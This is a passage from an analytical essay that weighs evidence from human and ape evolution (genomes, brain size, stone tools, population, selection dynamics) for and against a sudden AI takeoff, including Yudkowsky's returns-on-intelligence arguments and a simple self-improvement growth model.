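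In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (*Nature*, 2025), Yoo, Rhie and colleagues filled in nearly all of those gaps for six species, including the chimpanzee. They found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align with another or didn't match it one to one. The "99% the same" figure describes letters within the stretches that line up, while the new one describes how much doesn't line up cleanly, so "at least 12.5% different" shouldn't replace it. The range also covers several apes, some of them much more distant from each other than we are from chimpanzees. Much of the DNA involved is repetitive material around the middles and ends of chromosomes, and part of the measured difference reflects the difficulty of aligning repeats. Each ape has also gained, duplicated or lost slightly more than 1,000 genes compared with humans.

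These percentages are of little use for the argument about AI, because most changed letters do little or nothing and a few do a great deal. *The Gliocentric Brain* traces ARHGAP11B's power to expand the cortex to the replacement of a single C by a G. Mice and rats differ by more than 20% on the measure that gives humans and chimpanzees 4%, yet there is no gap in achievement between them like the one between humans and chimpanzees. Even the conservative count of 35 million single-letter differences leaves plenty of room for complicated change. Perhaps half of them arose on the human side of the split, and natural selection needed only a tiny fraction of those to alter the brain in many separate ways.

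Biologists are still trying to find that fraction. Some of the best candidates are the thousands of known human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that stayed almost unchanged across other animals and then changed quickly in humans. When laboratories compared the human and chimpanzee versions of these and similar regions in cultured cells, 30% to 60% differed in how strongly they switched genes on. Lancaster thinks only a very small percentage matter much in the brain. So neither shared DNA nor the 95% figure from Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* can establish the premise that the change was small, but the anatomy is better evidence for it.

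### More capacity or new modules

Many psychologists have proposed a single ability that makes us human, such as grammar, imitation, or understanding that other people have beliefs. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi rejected all of these "silver bullet" theories in their 2024 paper, *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that genetic changes increased our general capacity, meaning how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They also argue that other apes show at least some success in nearly every supposedly human domain, but fall behind as tasks require them to keep track of more things at once. Apes are also slower than humans at simple learning that has nothing to do with language or social life.

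Cantlon and Piantadosi's proposal is relevant here because it explains how an increase in capacity alone could produce new abilities. Suppose a learner sees the sequence *abbabbabb*. It can store nine letters or the rule "repeat *abb* three times", which is shorter and also predicts what comes next. But it can discover the rule only if it can hold enough of the sequence. A learner that remembers just *ab* or *aba* cannot notice the repetition in *abab*. Cantlon and Piantadosi ran a model that searched for the shortest program able to generate each sequence. With very short sequences, no program was shorter than the data, so even an ideal learner could only memorize. Patterns became discoverable once memory exceeded four or five items. They argue that analogies, nested sentences and the rules of counting all require holding about four items in memory, so a modest gain in capacity could make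 all of them possible at once.

They also cite a theorem from computer science. A computer whose memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer can recognize only the simplest class of patterns, but one with slightly more memory can recognize more complex ones. The theorem is better as an illustration than as evidence because it concerns inputs of unlimited length, and every human or ape brain has a fixed amount of memory.

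Cantlon and Piantadosi's own review includes a result that counts against the four-item threshold. After a year of practice at remembering numerals that flashed on a screen, chimpanzees performed within the human range with five items. With six, they reached 65% accuracy, compared with 80% for people. If remembering four or five items fully explained the difference between humans and chimpanzees, these chimpanzees should already be past the threshold. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reasonably reply that combining four items into a rule demands more than remembering where they were, but the threshold then becomes much harder to locate.

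Cantlon and Piantadosi describe the human change as an increase in the density of cortical neurons, but Lancaster finds that our density is typical of primates and only our total number of neurons is unusual. Cantlon and Piantadosi's biology therefore needs some adjustment, though their theory might work equally well with a larger total.

Another objection is that the tests may exaggerate the gap. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) responds to a narrower theory about memory for sequences, but its criticism applies to some of the same evidence. In typical experiments, an animal must tell one arbitrary order of colours from another, while humans come to the task after a lifetime of counting, reading and games. The researchers instead used a tube in which a paper towel would catch food only if the towel went in first. One chimpanzee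 learned to tell the orders apart after 324 trials, whereas bonobos in an earlier experiment with arbitrary sequences had failed after 2,400. Children given a version without this causal link found the task difficult until the age of 10 or 11. One successful chimpanzee is weak evidence, and too few animals finished to compare the two versions. Still, the result for children suggests that schooling accounts for some of what looks like inborn capacity.

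Some researchers still argue that the difference is one of kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes theories on which only humans grasp relations between relations, or build structures that contain smaller structures of the same type. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) describes a similar idea, that human brains run a symbol system, which can combine a limited set of elements into endlessly many expressions and then operate on them. The encyclopedia also mentions a compromise in which every human ability exists somewhere in the animal kingdom but only humans have them all. Cantlon and Piantadosi count apes' partial success as evidence for their own view, but it is also compatible with this compromise.

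### A bigger model or a new algorithm

If larger brains explain most of the difference between human and chimpanzee abilities, the human case resembles training a larger neural network without changing its design, a parallel Cantlon and Piantadosi draw themselves. They note that in chess, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods with more computing power overtook systems that experts had tailored to the problem. A larger model needs more chips, money and time, so developers and their rivals could see the build-up before a threshold, though the resulting abilities might still surprise them. Cantlon and Piantadosi call their theory one of strict continuity, but much like Yudkowsky and Soares's account of thresholds, it predicts sharp changes in ability from small increases in capacity.

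If the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence comes mostly from how the brain is reorganized, the better comparison is with finding a new algorithm. Engineers could run it on computers they already own, without waiting for bigger ones. There could then be an overhang, a stock of unused resources that a new idea can suddenly exploit, and outsiders might see very little sign of it beforehand.

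Present anatomical evidence favours size over wiring as the explanation for the cognitive gap between humans and chimpanzees, mainly because decades of searching have found so few brain parts unique to humans. But the wiring did change, and counting neurons could easily miss a small circuit with a large effect. Enlarging a chimpanzee brain to 86 billion neurons without changing anything else would settle the question, but nobody can do that experiment.

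## How sudden the human rise was

The argument from chimpanzees works only if the gap in power opened abruptly. Part of the evidence Yudkowsky gave for this in 2008 was a sudden improvement in human artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago. Whether the rise looks abrupt depends heavily on the measure. Brains grew over millions of years and stone tools became complicated over hundreds of thousands, but most human population growth has come since 1800.

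### Brain size

Brains don't fossilize, but the inside of a skull shows how large the brain was. The earliest hominins had brains of around 350 cm³, slightly smaller than those of today's great apes, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. Researchers agree that brain volume then rose about fourfold, but disagree about whether it rose steadily or in steps. The stepped view is a version of punctuated equilibrium, in which species barely change for long periods and then change quickly.

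Du, Zipkin and colleagues compared the two views in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018), using skulls between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old. Their sample was 94 fossils from 13 species, according to George Washington University's *Brain size of human ancestors evolved gradually over 3 million years* (2018). They averaged brain sizes in 200,000-year bins and fitted six statistical models, including steady growth, no trend, random drift, and a long period of stasis followed by a different pattern. Steady growth fitted best by a wide margin. Between 64% and 88% of the increase came from brains growing within lineages, depending on how many species one recognizes. The rest came from larger-brained species appearing and smaller-brained ones dying out.

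This smooth trend may still include bursts of faster growth. Du and colleagues calculated that steady natural selection of ordinary strength would enlarge brains by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years. Brains within lineages grew more slowly than this in all but one period. The researchers suspect that selection for larger brains came in episodes, separated by pauses too short to show in the fossil record. Any bursts must have been modest, though, because total growth in each period was modest.

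Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, studied brain size in 285 skulls, adjusting for body mass. Because the relationships between hominin species and the exact ages of the fossils are uncertain, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 possible family trees, each paired with a different version of the data. Relative brain size grew within species, and it grew faster in later species than in earlier ones, with Neanderthals fastest of all. The researchers call the pattern gradual but accelerating, and say it contradicts the usual punctuated account.

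Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found that brain size grew in steps, using similar data: a series of 233 specimens merged from 14 earlier studies. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about the end of the last ice age. It has shrunk slightly since. The boundaries between these phases are uncertain by several hundred thousand years.

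The gradual and stepwise accounts differ less in abruptness than the dispute suggests. Even the shorter of Gingerich's growth phases lasted half a million years, or about 20,000 generations. His long-run trend corresponds to a doubling every 1.7 million years, or roughly 0.001% growth per generation.

### Stone tools

| Tools | Approximate dates | What people made |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known | 3.3 million years ago | Simple flakes and cores |
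| Oldowan | From about 2.5 million years ago | Sharp flakes struck from cobbles |
| Acheulean | 1.7 million–130,000 years ago | Handaxes and cleavers |
| Levallois and hafted tools | First appear 770,000–126,000 years ago | Flakes shaped in advance on the core, and stone blades fixed to handles |
| African Middle Stone Age | 300,000–40,000 years ago | Prepared flakes and points, later with pigments and beads |

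Very little changed for most of this history. Hominins made Acheulean tools for more than 1.5 million years, longer than any other technology has lasted, according to *Genesis of Behaviorally Modern Homo sapiens*. These tools were still an advance on earlier ones. *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior* reports that modern volunteers used the same elementary actions to reproduce earlier tools and late Acheulean tools, but combined those actions in more complex sequences for the late Acheulean tools.

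Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when tools became too complicated for one person to reinvent. After that point, toolmakers must have relied on cumulative culture, meaning technique that builds up over generations. They counted the steps needed to make each kind of tool and compared the counts with a baseline drawn from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, attempts by people who had never worked stone, and flakes struck at random in experiments.

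*ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (Arizona State University, 2024) reports that tools from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago took one to six steps to make, all within the baseline. Tools from 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps, and the top of that range slightly exceeds the baseline. Later tools took five to 18.

The most elaborate tools gained one step in 1.2 million years and then 11 steps in 600,000. That is a sharp acceleration by archaeological standards, but the later pace still averages only one extra step about every 55,000 years. The date is also a minimum, because hominins may have accumulated knowledge about food, wood or animal skins long before then, and most of that would have left no trace.

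The timing suggests that our species didn't start the process. Complex tools first appeared some 300,000 years before the earliest *Homo sapiens*, and possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

### Symbolic behaviour

The best case for a sudden change in the mind itself came from Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006) reprints passages from a 2000 article in which Klein argued that fully modern behaviour appeared only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. Before then, he argued, people made much the same tools everywhere, buried their dead simply and left no unequivocal art. He proposed that a helpful genetic mutation caused the shift and enabled modern humans to spread.

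This is close to the leap in Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, but it is hard to test. Klein (1995) acknowledged that the supposed change was in the brain's organization, which fossil skulls reveal little about. According to Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over*, he hoped geneticists would identify and date the genes involved. The article reported an early result on a language-related gene as support for his theory. But American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* recounts that at least one gene variant researchers had linked to modern behaviour later turned up in Neanderthal DNA.

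McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that the revolution was an illusion created by too much attention to Europe. They found blades, bone tools, long-distance trade, pigments and art in Africa from tens of thousands of years before Klein's date. These appeared at sites far apart in space and time, which McBrearty and Brooks took as evidence that Africans assembled modern behaviour gradually and later carried it elsewhere.

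Several well-known finds fit their case. People were mixing pigments and piercing shells for ornaments around 100,000 years ago, and engraving geometric designs at Blombos Cave in South Africa by about 80,000 years ago, according to *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*. *Organization of residential space, site function variability, and seasonality of activities* describes Neanderthals wearing eagle talons, hafting tools and burying their dead at roughly the same time. If Neanderthals developed these habits independently, a mutation in our own species can't be the explanation.

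More recently, Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, rejected the view that modern behaviour appeared suddenly as a package, without fully endorsing gradual accumulation. They reviewed the African evidence region by region and found no threshold at which modern behaviour was complete and no steady, continent-wide progress. Innovations appeared in different places at different times and lasted for different periods, with long stretches in which nothing accumulated. They attribute this variation mainly to population size and contact between populations, and see no direct link to a change in the brain.

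Even a real burst of invention 50,000 years ago wouldn't be good evidence of a new kind of brain. *Game-Changing Innovations* presents a model in which one invention changes the conditions for making others, so culture shifts abruptly without any biological change. It also warns that gradual change can look sudden when few artefacts survive. The artefacts Yudkowsky cited are therefore much weaker evidence for a mental threshold than they seemed in 2008.

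### Population and ecological dominance

Humans became widespread long before they became numerous. Modern humans expanded out of Africa around 70,000 years ago, and by about 40,000 years ago every other hominin in the lands they entered was gone. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas also disappeared after people arrived, though researchers still debate how much hunting and climate each contributed.

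Yet by Hanson's figures, the world held only about four million people when farming began. It now holds more than eight billion, which is 11 doublings. The first eight took until about 1800 and averaged some 1,200 years each, while the last three averaged a little over 70 years. Nearly all the population growth, and the spread of farmland, mines and cities that came with it, happened after the human brain had stopped growing.

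This curve is the steepest of the four and best matches what people mean by human dominance, but it is still continuous. World population grew fastest in the 1960s, at little more than 2% a year.

### The same history on three time axes

Much of the disagreement about how sudden the rise was comes from the choice of timescale. The table shows how far from the right-hand edge each change would begin on three charts of human history, each a metre wide and ending today.

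| Change | Start (years ago) | 500-million-year chart | 7-million-year chart | 10,000-year chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sustained brain growth | 2 million | 4 mm | 286 mm | Off the chart |
| Complex stone tools | 600,000 | 1.2 mm | 86 mm | Off the chart |
| Pigments and shell ornaments | 100,000 | 0.2 mm | 14 mm | Off the chart |
| Farming | 11,000 | 0.02 mm | 1.6 mm | Just off the chart |
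| Industry | 250 | 0.0005 mm | 0.04 mm | 25 mm |

The first chart covers most of the history of animals, and everything distinctively human fits within the thickness of a few pencil lines, so brains, tools and cities all seem to arrive at once. The second chart covers only the time since the split from the chimpanzee lineage, and there the changes appear at different times. Brain growth takes up more than a quarter of the width, while population stays flat until a spike at the very end. On the third chart, brain size hardly changes, and population rises slowly for more than nine-tenths of the width, then steeply in the last few centimetres.

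The right chart depends on the question. The long axis is better for comparing the human rise with the pace of evolution, and the short one is better for judging how much warning people alive at the time would have had.

In the 2021 log, Yudkowsky measures the human rise against evolutionary time, in which he calls 10,000 years an eyeblink. He translates this roughly into a month between AI that is mediocre at improving itself and AI that is great at it, though he adds that it might be an hour. But if 10,000 years does correspond to a month, the 600,000 years since complex tools appeared correspond to five years, and the two million years since brains began their sustained growth correspond to nearly 17. On that scale, the human precedent includes a long period of visible build-up before the final month.

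### When culture overtook genes

Christiano drew on the same history to predict that AI would overtake human researchers when it became roughly as fast as they were. He asked why this should happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. That, he said, would be like predicting that cultural evolution will be infinitely fast, when the more obvious prediction is that it overtakes biological evolution "exactly when it's as fast as evolution." Yudkowsky, who wrote of "hominid intelligence" rather than culture, asked when exactly in hominid history it had been as fast as evolution. He doubted that anyone could say what the vertical axis should be on a graph of such a crossover, for hominids or for AI.

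Part of the comparison between cultural and biological change can be measured. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the width of arrowheads and the length of houses, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Both kinds of rate look slower over longer intervals because spurts, pauses and reversals average out, so a fair comparison has to use intervals of equal length. Over one year, a typical artefact measurement changed by 2.2% and a typical body measurement by 1.4%. Over 1,000 years, they changed by 42% and 6%.

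Culture is clearly faster, then, but these data can't show when it became faster. They come from things like pottery, clay pipes and longhouses, and include nothing from the Oldowan or Acheulean.

Two of the earlier results together suggest that culture began to change faster than genes around 600,000 years ago, taking brain volume as a rough measure of genetic change and the longest toolmaking sequence as a rough measure of cultural change. Between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, brain volume grew by about 65% on Gingerich's long-run trend, while the longest sequence grew by 17%, from six steps to seven. Since then, brain volume has grown by about 28% on the same trend and the longest sequence by 157%.

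This measure is crude, because there is no reason to treat a 10% longer procedure as equivalent to a 10% larger brain. Other measures give very different dates. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine compare how much genes and culture shape human evolution, and argue that culture is overtaking genes only now (University of Maine, *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*). They have also proposed a way to measure the speed of this shift (Nautilus, *Has culture overtaken genes in human evolution*).

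Yudkowsky was therefore right that the question has no single answer. But if the crossover came 600,000 years ago, people went on hunting and gathering for almost all of the time since, which is nothing like an explosion. The evidence from stone tools fits Christiano's picture of a quiet crossover fairly well.

### Whether *Homo erectus* counts as a precursor

Whether the human rise was discontinuous depends partly on whether the extinct hominins count as intermediates. Christiano argued that before anyone can train a really powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky replied that before you can evolve a human you can evolve a *Homo erectus*, "a slightly worse human." He meant that a precursor can be close in design and still achieve very little. He said the same of chimpanzees, which he estimated have at least 95% of our "brain tech" and less than 10% of our environmental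 impact.

*Homo erectus* achieved a good deal compared with a chimpanzee. It lived across much of Asia as well as Africa, made handaxes, and controlled fire by about a million years ago. It also lasted about 1.8 million years, six times as long as our species has so far. It seems a reasonable intermediate in range and technology, but its population and effect on the landscape were much closer to the chimpanzee's than to ours.

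The abilities of the intermediate species also don't closely follow brain size. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain barely larger than a chimpanzee's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts it at around 430 cm³ and reports that the species made sophisticated tools between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago.

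Part of the gap we see today exists because all of these species died out. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, few people would describe the difference between apes and humans as a leap. Modern humans probably helped drive them extinct, so the lack of surviving intermediates is not evidence that none existed.

Early *Homo sapiens* is a harder problem for the threshold argument. People have had brains about as large as ours for nearly 300,000 years, and for about 96% of that time they lived by foraging, in small numbers. If *Homo erectus* doesn't count as an intermediate because it changed the world so little, then by the same test our species had not yet taken off 20,000 years ago. Yudkowsky answers that people later added "cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware", which could spread far faster than genes. That is consistent with a threshold in the brain, but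 it means that crossing it gave people the potential for power long before they had much.

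## What hominin brain growth says about returns on intelligence

The most careful version of the chimpanzee argument treats the gradual growth of hominin brains as evidence for a jump in AI, even though gradual growth seems to count against one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked about returns on cognitive investment, the extra problem-solving ability that comes from more computing power, a bigger brain or better algorithms. An AI that works on its own design could keep improving quickly if those returns stay high as a mind improves, but it will soon run out of improvements worth making if they dwindle.

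He tried to work out what the fossils imply about the causes of brain growth. He didn't want to settle this by comparing AI to a whole historical event, such as the invention of farming, because each side picks the event that suits it and the discussion stops there.

### The brain-size inference

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which leaves less for muscle or for fighting infection. Natural selection therefore tends to even out how much an extra calorie adds to fitness in different parts of the body. Suppose an extra calorie a day would add more to an animal's fitness in the immune system than in the brain. Animals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would then outbreed the rest. As the population shifted that way, extra immunity would become less valuable and extra thinking more valuable, until an extra calorie was equally useful in either.

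Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that it does the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy. The brain would shrink if hominins were already clever enough for everything that affected their survival, since they would benefit more from saving energy than from thinking better. It could also shrink if another part of the brain were the bottleneck, so that keeping the freed neurons brought no benefit.

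But hominin brains grew, and Yudkowsky infers from this that better algorithms raised the marginal return on brain tissue, so natural selection favored having more of it. He compares this to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If lighting becomes half as expensive and people respond by using three times as much, they end up spending 50% more on it. Likewise, hominins with more efficient brains ended up using more energy for thinking. For this to happen, more brain tissue still had to improve thinking, and better thinking still had to lead to more offspring.

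The argument's weak step is attributing the growth to better algorithms. If meat or cooking made calories easier to get, hominins could have supported larger brains without any improvement in wiring. Brains could also have grown without better wiring if living in larger groups made cleverness more useful. Yudkowsky was more cautious in his announcement, *New report*, writing that the rising returns were "presumably due to improved brain wiring algorithms". The growth is good evidence that bigger brains were a net benefit to hominins, but much weaker evidence about why.

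### No exchange rate between size and intelligence

Yudkowsky says we can't calculate a rate of return on brain size by dividing human achievements by the fourfold increase in size, because the brain's wiring changed too. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic", since selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so enlargement alone wouldn't have taken millions of years. Brain measurements support a larger role for size than he gives it. But a bigger brain also has disadvantages, including harder births, which could have slowed the enlargement.

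Comparisons among living people don't supply the missing number either. Brain size and IQ correlate at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease could affect both. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human intelligence, doesn't seem to have needed a brain even twice the normal size. Some people have brains 25% larger than others, so an increase of that size doesn't automatically produce a superintelligence.

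The hominin record rules out the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since human brains are only a few times as large as those of *Australopithecus*. Yudkowsky concludes that AI might make large gains on existing computers.

Anyone who counts the growth of hominin brains as evidence of high returns on intelligence also has to count the end of that growth, which suggests that the returns eventually stopped rising. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and our own have shrunk slightly since the last ice age. Yudkowsky grants in a footnote that the returns may have levelled off, but adds that this wouldn't mean people had stopped getting cleverer, since a brain can become more efficient without growing.

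### Stall or accelerate

Natural selection acted on hominin brains from outside, and it was no more effective when *Homo erectus* appeared than before. Yudkowsky sees no sign that each improvement took longer than the last. By commonly used dates, *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 2.3 million years and *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* about 1.6 million. He admits that species names are arbitrary markers, so he also points to brain size, which rose at a steady or slightly accelerating rate.

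A mind might instead improve through its own efforts, without an outside push. If it is poor at redesigning minds, it will make a few improvements and get stuck, but if it is good enough, each improvement will make it better at the work, and it will improve faster and faster. Yudkowsky calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough". A mind between the two could improve slowly and steadily, but he expects this to happen only in a narrow range of ability, because any improvement moves the mind closer to breakthrough.

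He describes the border with k, the neutron multiplication number that the 2025 book also uses to explain thresholds. For a mind, k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. Suppose an AI starts with an improvement worth one unit. If k is 0.9, this leads to a second improvement worth 0.9, a third worth 0.81, and so on. After n improvements the total is 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, and if k is below 1 the total can never exceed 1/(1 − k).

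| k | Total after 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 10 | 105 | 1,717 | 22 million |

The last two AIs would be hard to tell apart for the first hundred rounds, though only one of them has a limit on its total improvement. Even when k is 1.001, each improvement is only 0.1% larger than the one before. The total climbs steeply but never jumps, so this mechanism supports a continuous takeoff as much as a discontinuous one.

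The toy model assumes that k stays the same. Yudkowsky expects it to rise as an AI gets better at research, while sceptics expect it to fall as the easy improvements run out. If k begins at 1.1 and drops by 1% a round, the improvements grow for about ten rounds, then shrink, and their total never exceeds about 35. The model also assumes that the AI works alone. Real AI systems get constant help from engineers, so one that would stall by itself may keep improving for years.

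The model leaves out how long a round lasts, which greatly affects how fast growth happens. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was slow enough to control because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the doubling would have taken a tenth of a second. For an AI with a k of 1.001, the improvements double in size about every 693 rounds. That takes about a month if each round lasts an hour, and about 173 years if each round needs a three-month training run.

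*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this round length, or generation time, as a neglected part of the problem. An AI might revise its own surrounding software quickly, but designing better chips or training a successor could take months or years. In a model with separate rounds, growth can be faster than exponential, but it can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero. Rounds that short seem very unlikely for anything that involves factories. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids the problem by having the AI start by changing its own code and renting computers.

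The same paper raises a difficulty for the claim that hominin progress didn't slow down. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A graph of brain volume therefore can't show by itself whether the gains in ability were shrinking or growing.

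### Whether selection on brains grew stronger

Returns on intelligence might also have fallen despite steady progress if natural selection for it kept getting stronger. As hominins came to compete more with their wits, cleverness probably made more difference to who had children. If selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, later gains in intelligence may have required far more selection than the time they took suggests. Yudkowsky thinks stronger selection is very plausible, but gives several reasons why it can't save the hypothesis that returns fell steeply.

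His first reason is that if the leading species had met ever harder problems, others would have had time to catch up, just as many species are poisonous. This isn't very convincing, because Neanderthals did come close, and modern humans probably helped drive them extinct. Chimpanzees would have caught up only if selection had been pushing them in the same direction.

Second, a mutation that is useful only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common, although many unrelated mutations can spread at once. Even very strong selection therefore can't build an elaborate new organ in a few hundred thousand generations. This fits the finding that a human brain looks like a larger version of an ape's.

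His best reason is mathematical. If a new mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage of s, so that they leave 1 + s offspring for every one that others leave, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. Spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations, or nearly 220,000 years for hominins. If each new improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the last, brain evolution would have slowed to almost nothing, but it didn't slow that much, at least until fairly recently.

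But this sets a lower bound on returns in fitness, not in intelligence. If people preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer than their rivals, a tiny gain in ability could bring a large gain in offspring, and brains would keep evolving even while the gains in ability shrank. Yudkowsky accepts that any such effect should lower our estimate of what AI would gain, since an AI working on a scientific problem gets no extra benefit from being a little cleverer than its neighbours, but he doesn't say by how much. Great ability can also bring few extra offspring, as with von Neumann, who had only one child.

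Yudkowsky writes that stronger selection should also make us suspect that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees because natural selection did far more work on human brains, with ordinary returns on each bit of work. That is compatible with his case for self-improving AI, which needs only that returns didn't collapse. But it undercuts the simpler argument, which assumes that a *small* change to an ape's brain made an enormous difference.

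### Evolution's difficulties and engineers' difficulties

Even a perfect record of how hard each step was for natural selection wouldn't show how hard the same step will be for engineers. Yudkowsky expects every step to be easier for engineers, because they can plan several moves ahead, while evolution needs every intermediate form to work. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are efficient but extremely rare in living things, because a partly formed wheel is useless. Evolution's advantage is a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

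Yudkowsky tests this with an imaginary history in which engineers take 80 years to build an AI on the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. This is logically possible, because engineers could find both stages easier than evolution did but save much more time on the first. He would still be astonished to see them struggle with the second stage after managing the first, because evolution had done nearly all the work by the time of *Homo erectus*, and human intelligence looks to him like a small addition to chimpanzee intelligence.

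The argument is reasonable if engineers build minds in roughly the order evolution did. If they don't, the last two million years of evolution are weak evidence about the last few years of engineering. Yudkowsky wrote that if the 80-and-90-year history turned out to be true, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything much like one, as they had already done with chess. AI development has gone somewhat that way, since language models could write passable essays long before any robot could feed itself in the wild.

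### Seeing only the successes

Any species that can study its own evolution will find that intelligence evolved in its past, whether intelligence appears on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this observation selection effect, which weakens any inference from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth to the conclusion that it evolves easily. Inferences from hominin brain growth have the same problem. Bigger brains may have stopped being advantageous in a great many lineages, and we would still be descended from one in which they remained so.

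Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. That favours theories with many observers, so intelligence is probably easy to evolve. Some people distrust this answer because it hardly depends on the evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. We can then learn little from our own existence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, so we need evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort.

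Timing is one kind of evidence about how unlikely the steps in evolution were. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, each of which normally takes far longer than that. A few succeed by luck. For them, a lock that usually takes ten hours will have taken about as long as one that usually takes a hundred, and the five openings will be scattered over the five hours. So if evolution had to pass several extremely unlikely steps, a species that resulted from them should find them spread out across its planet's history.

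If the Earth's history is scaled to five hours, the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is about 16 seconds. The chance that a given hard step happened that quickly is less than half a percent. Other animals had reached a fair level of intelligence long before, so the period could start earlier. Yudkowsky also considers the last 50 million years, going back to mouse-like ancestors. On the same scale, that is a little over three minutes, and the chance of a given hard step happening in that time is about 5%. He concludes that a hard step in this period is improbable but not impossible, and that any really unlikely step probably came before mice.

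Other intelligent animals provide a second kind of evidence. Shulman points out, in slides on the same subject, that octopuses, crows and elephants all descend from a common ancestor resembling a flatworm. Intelligence of their sort evolved several times from that starting point, so it is probably not very hard to reach. Shulman leaves open in the slides whether the step from their level to ours is hard. That step matters most here, and the case for it depends mainly on timing.

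Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve under some assumptions, though the evidence rules out many particular ways it might be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes their statement that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", by which they meant the argument that human-level AI is feasible. Whether it would arrive gradually is a separate question, and the absence of a hard step near the end implies only that the path from ape to human was fairly smooth.

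### Algorithms and hardware since 2013

Yudkowsky was confident that better software would bring higher returns than more hardware. He wrote that most of the progress in AI had come from software, and that the same seemed true of hominins. He thought it entirely pointless to forecast AI by extrapolating computing power. Computer chess supported his view. By his figures, IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and used 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion.

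Language models have turned out differently. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) analyses 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. It attributes 80–90% of the performance differences among the most capable models to differences in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training more than 10,000 times as efficient over roughly a decade, while training compute grew about ten-millionfold.

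Much of the algorithmic gain also depends on having that compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small language models to see how much each had helped. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Two other changes, which help more as training runs get larger, accounted for 88% of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The largest models they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the 88% figure relies on a long extrapolation.

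Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which finds the evidence good, reports that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The advantage was equivalent to having six times as much compute when training used about 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as much when it used 10¹⁷.

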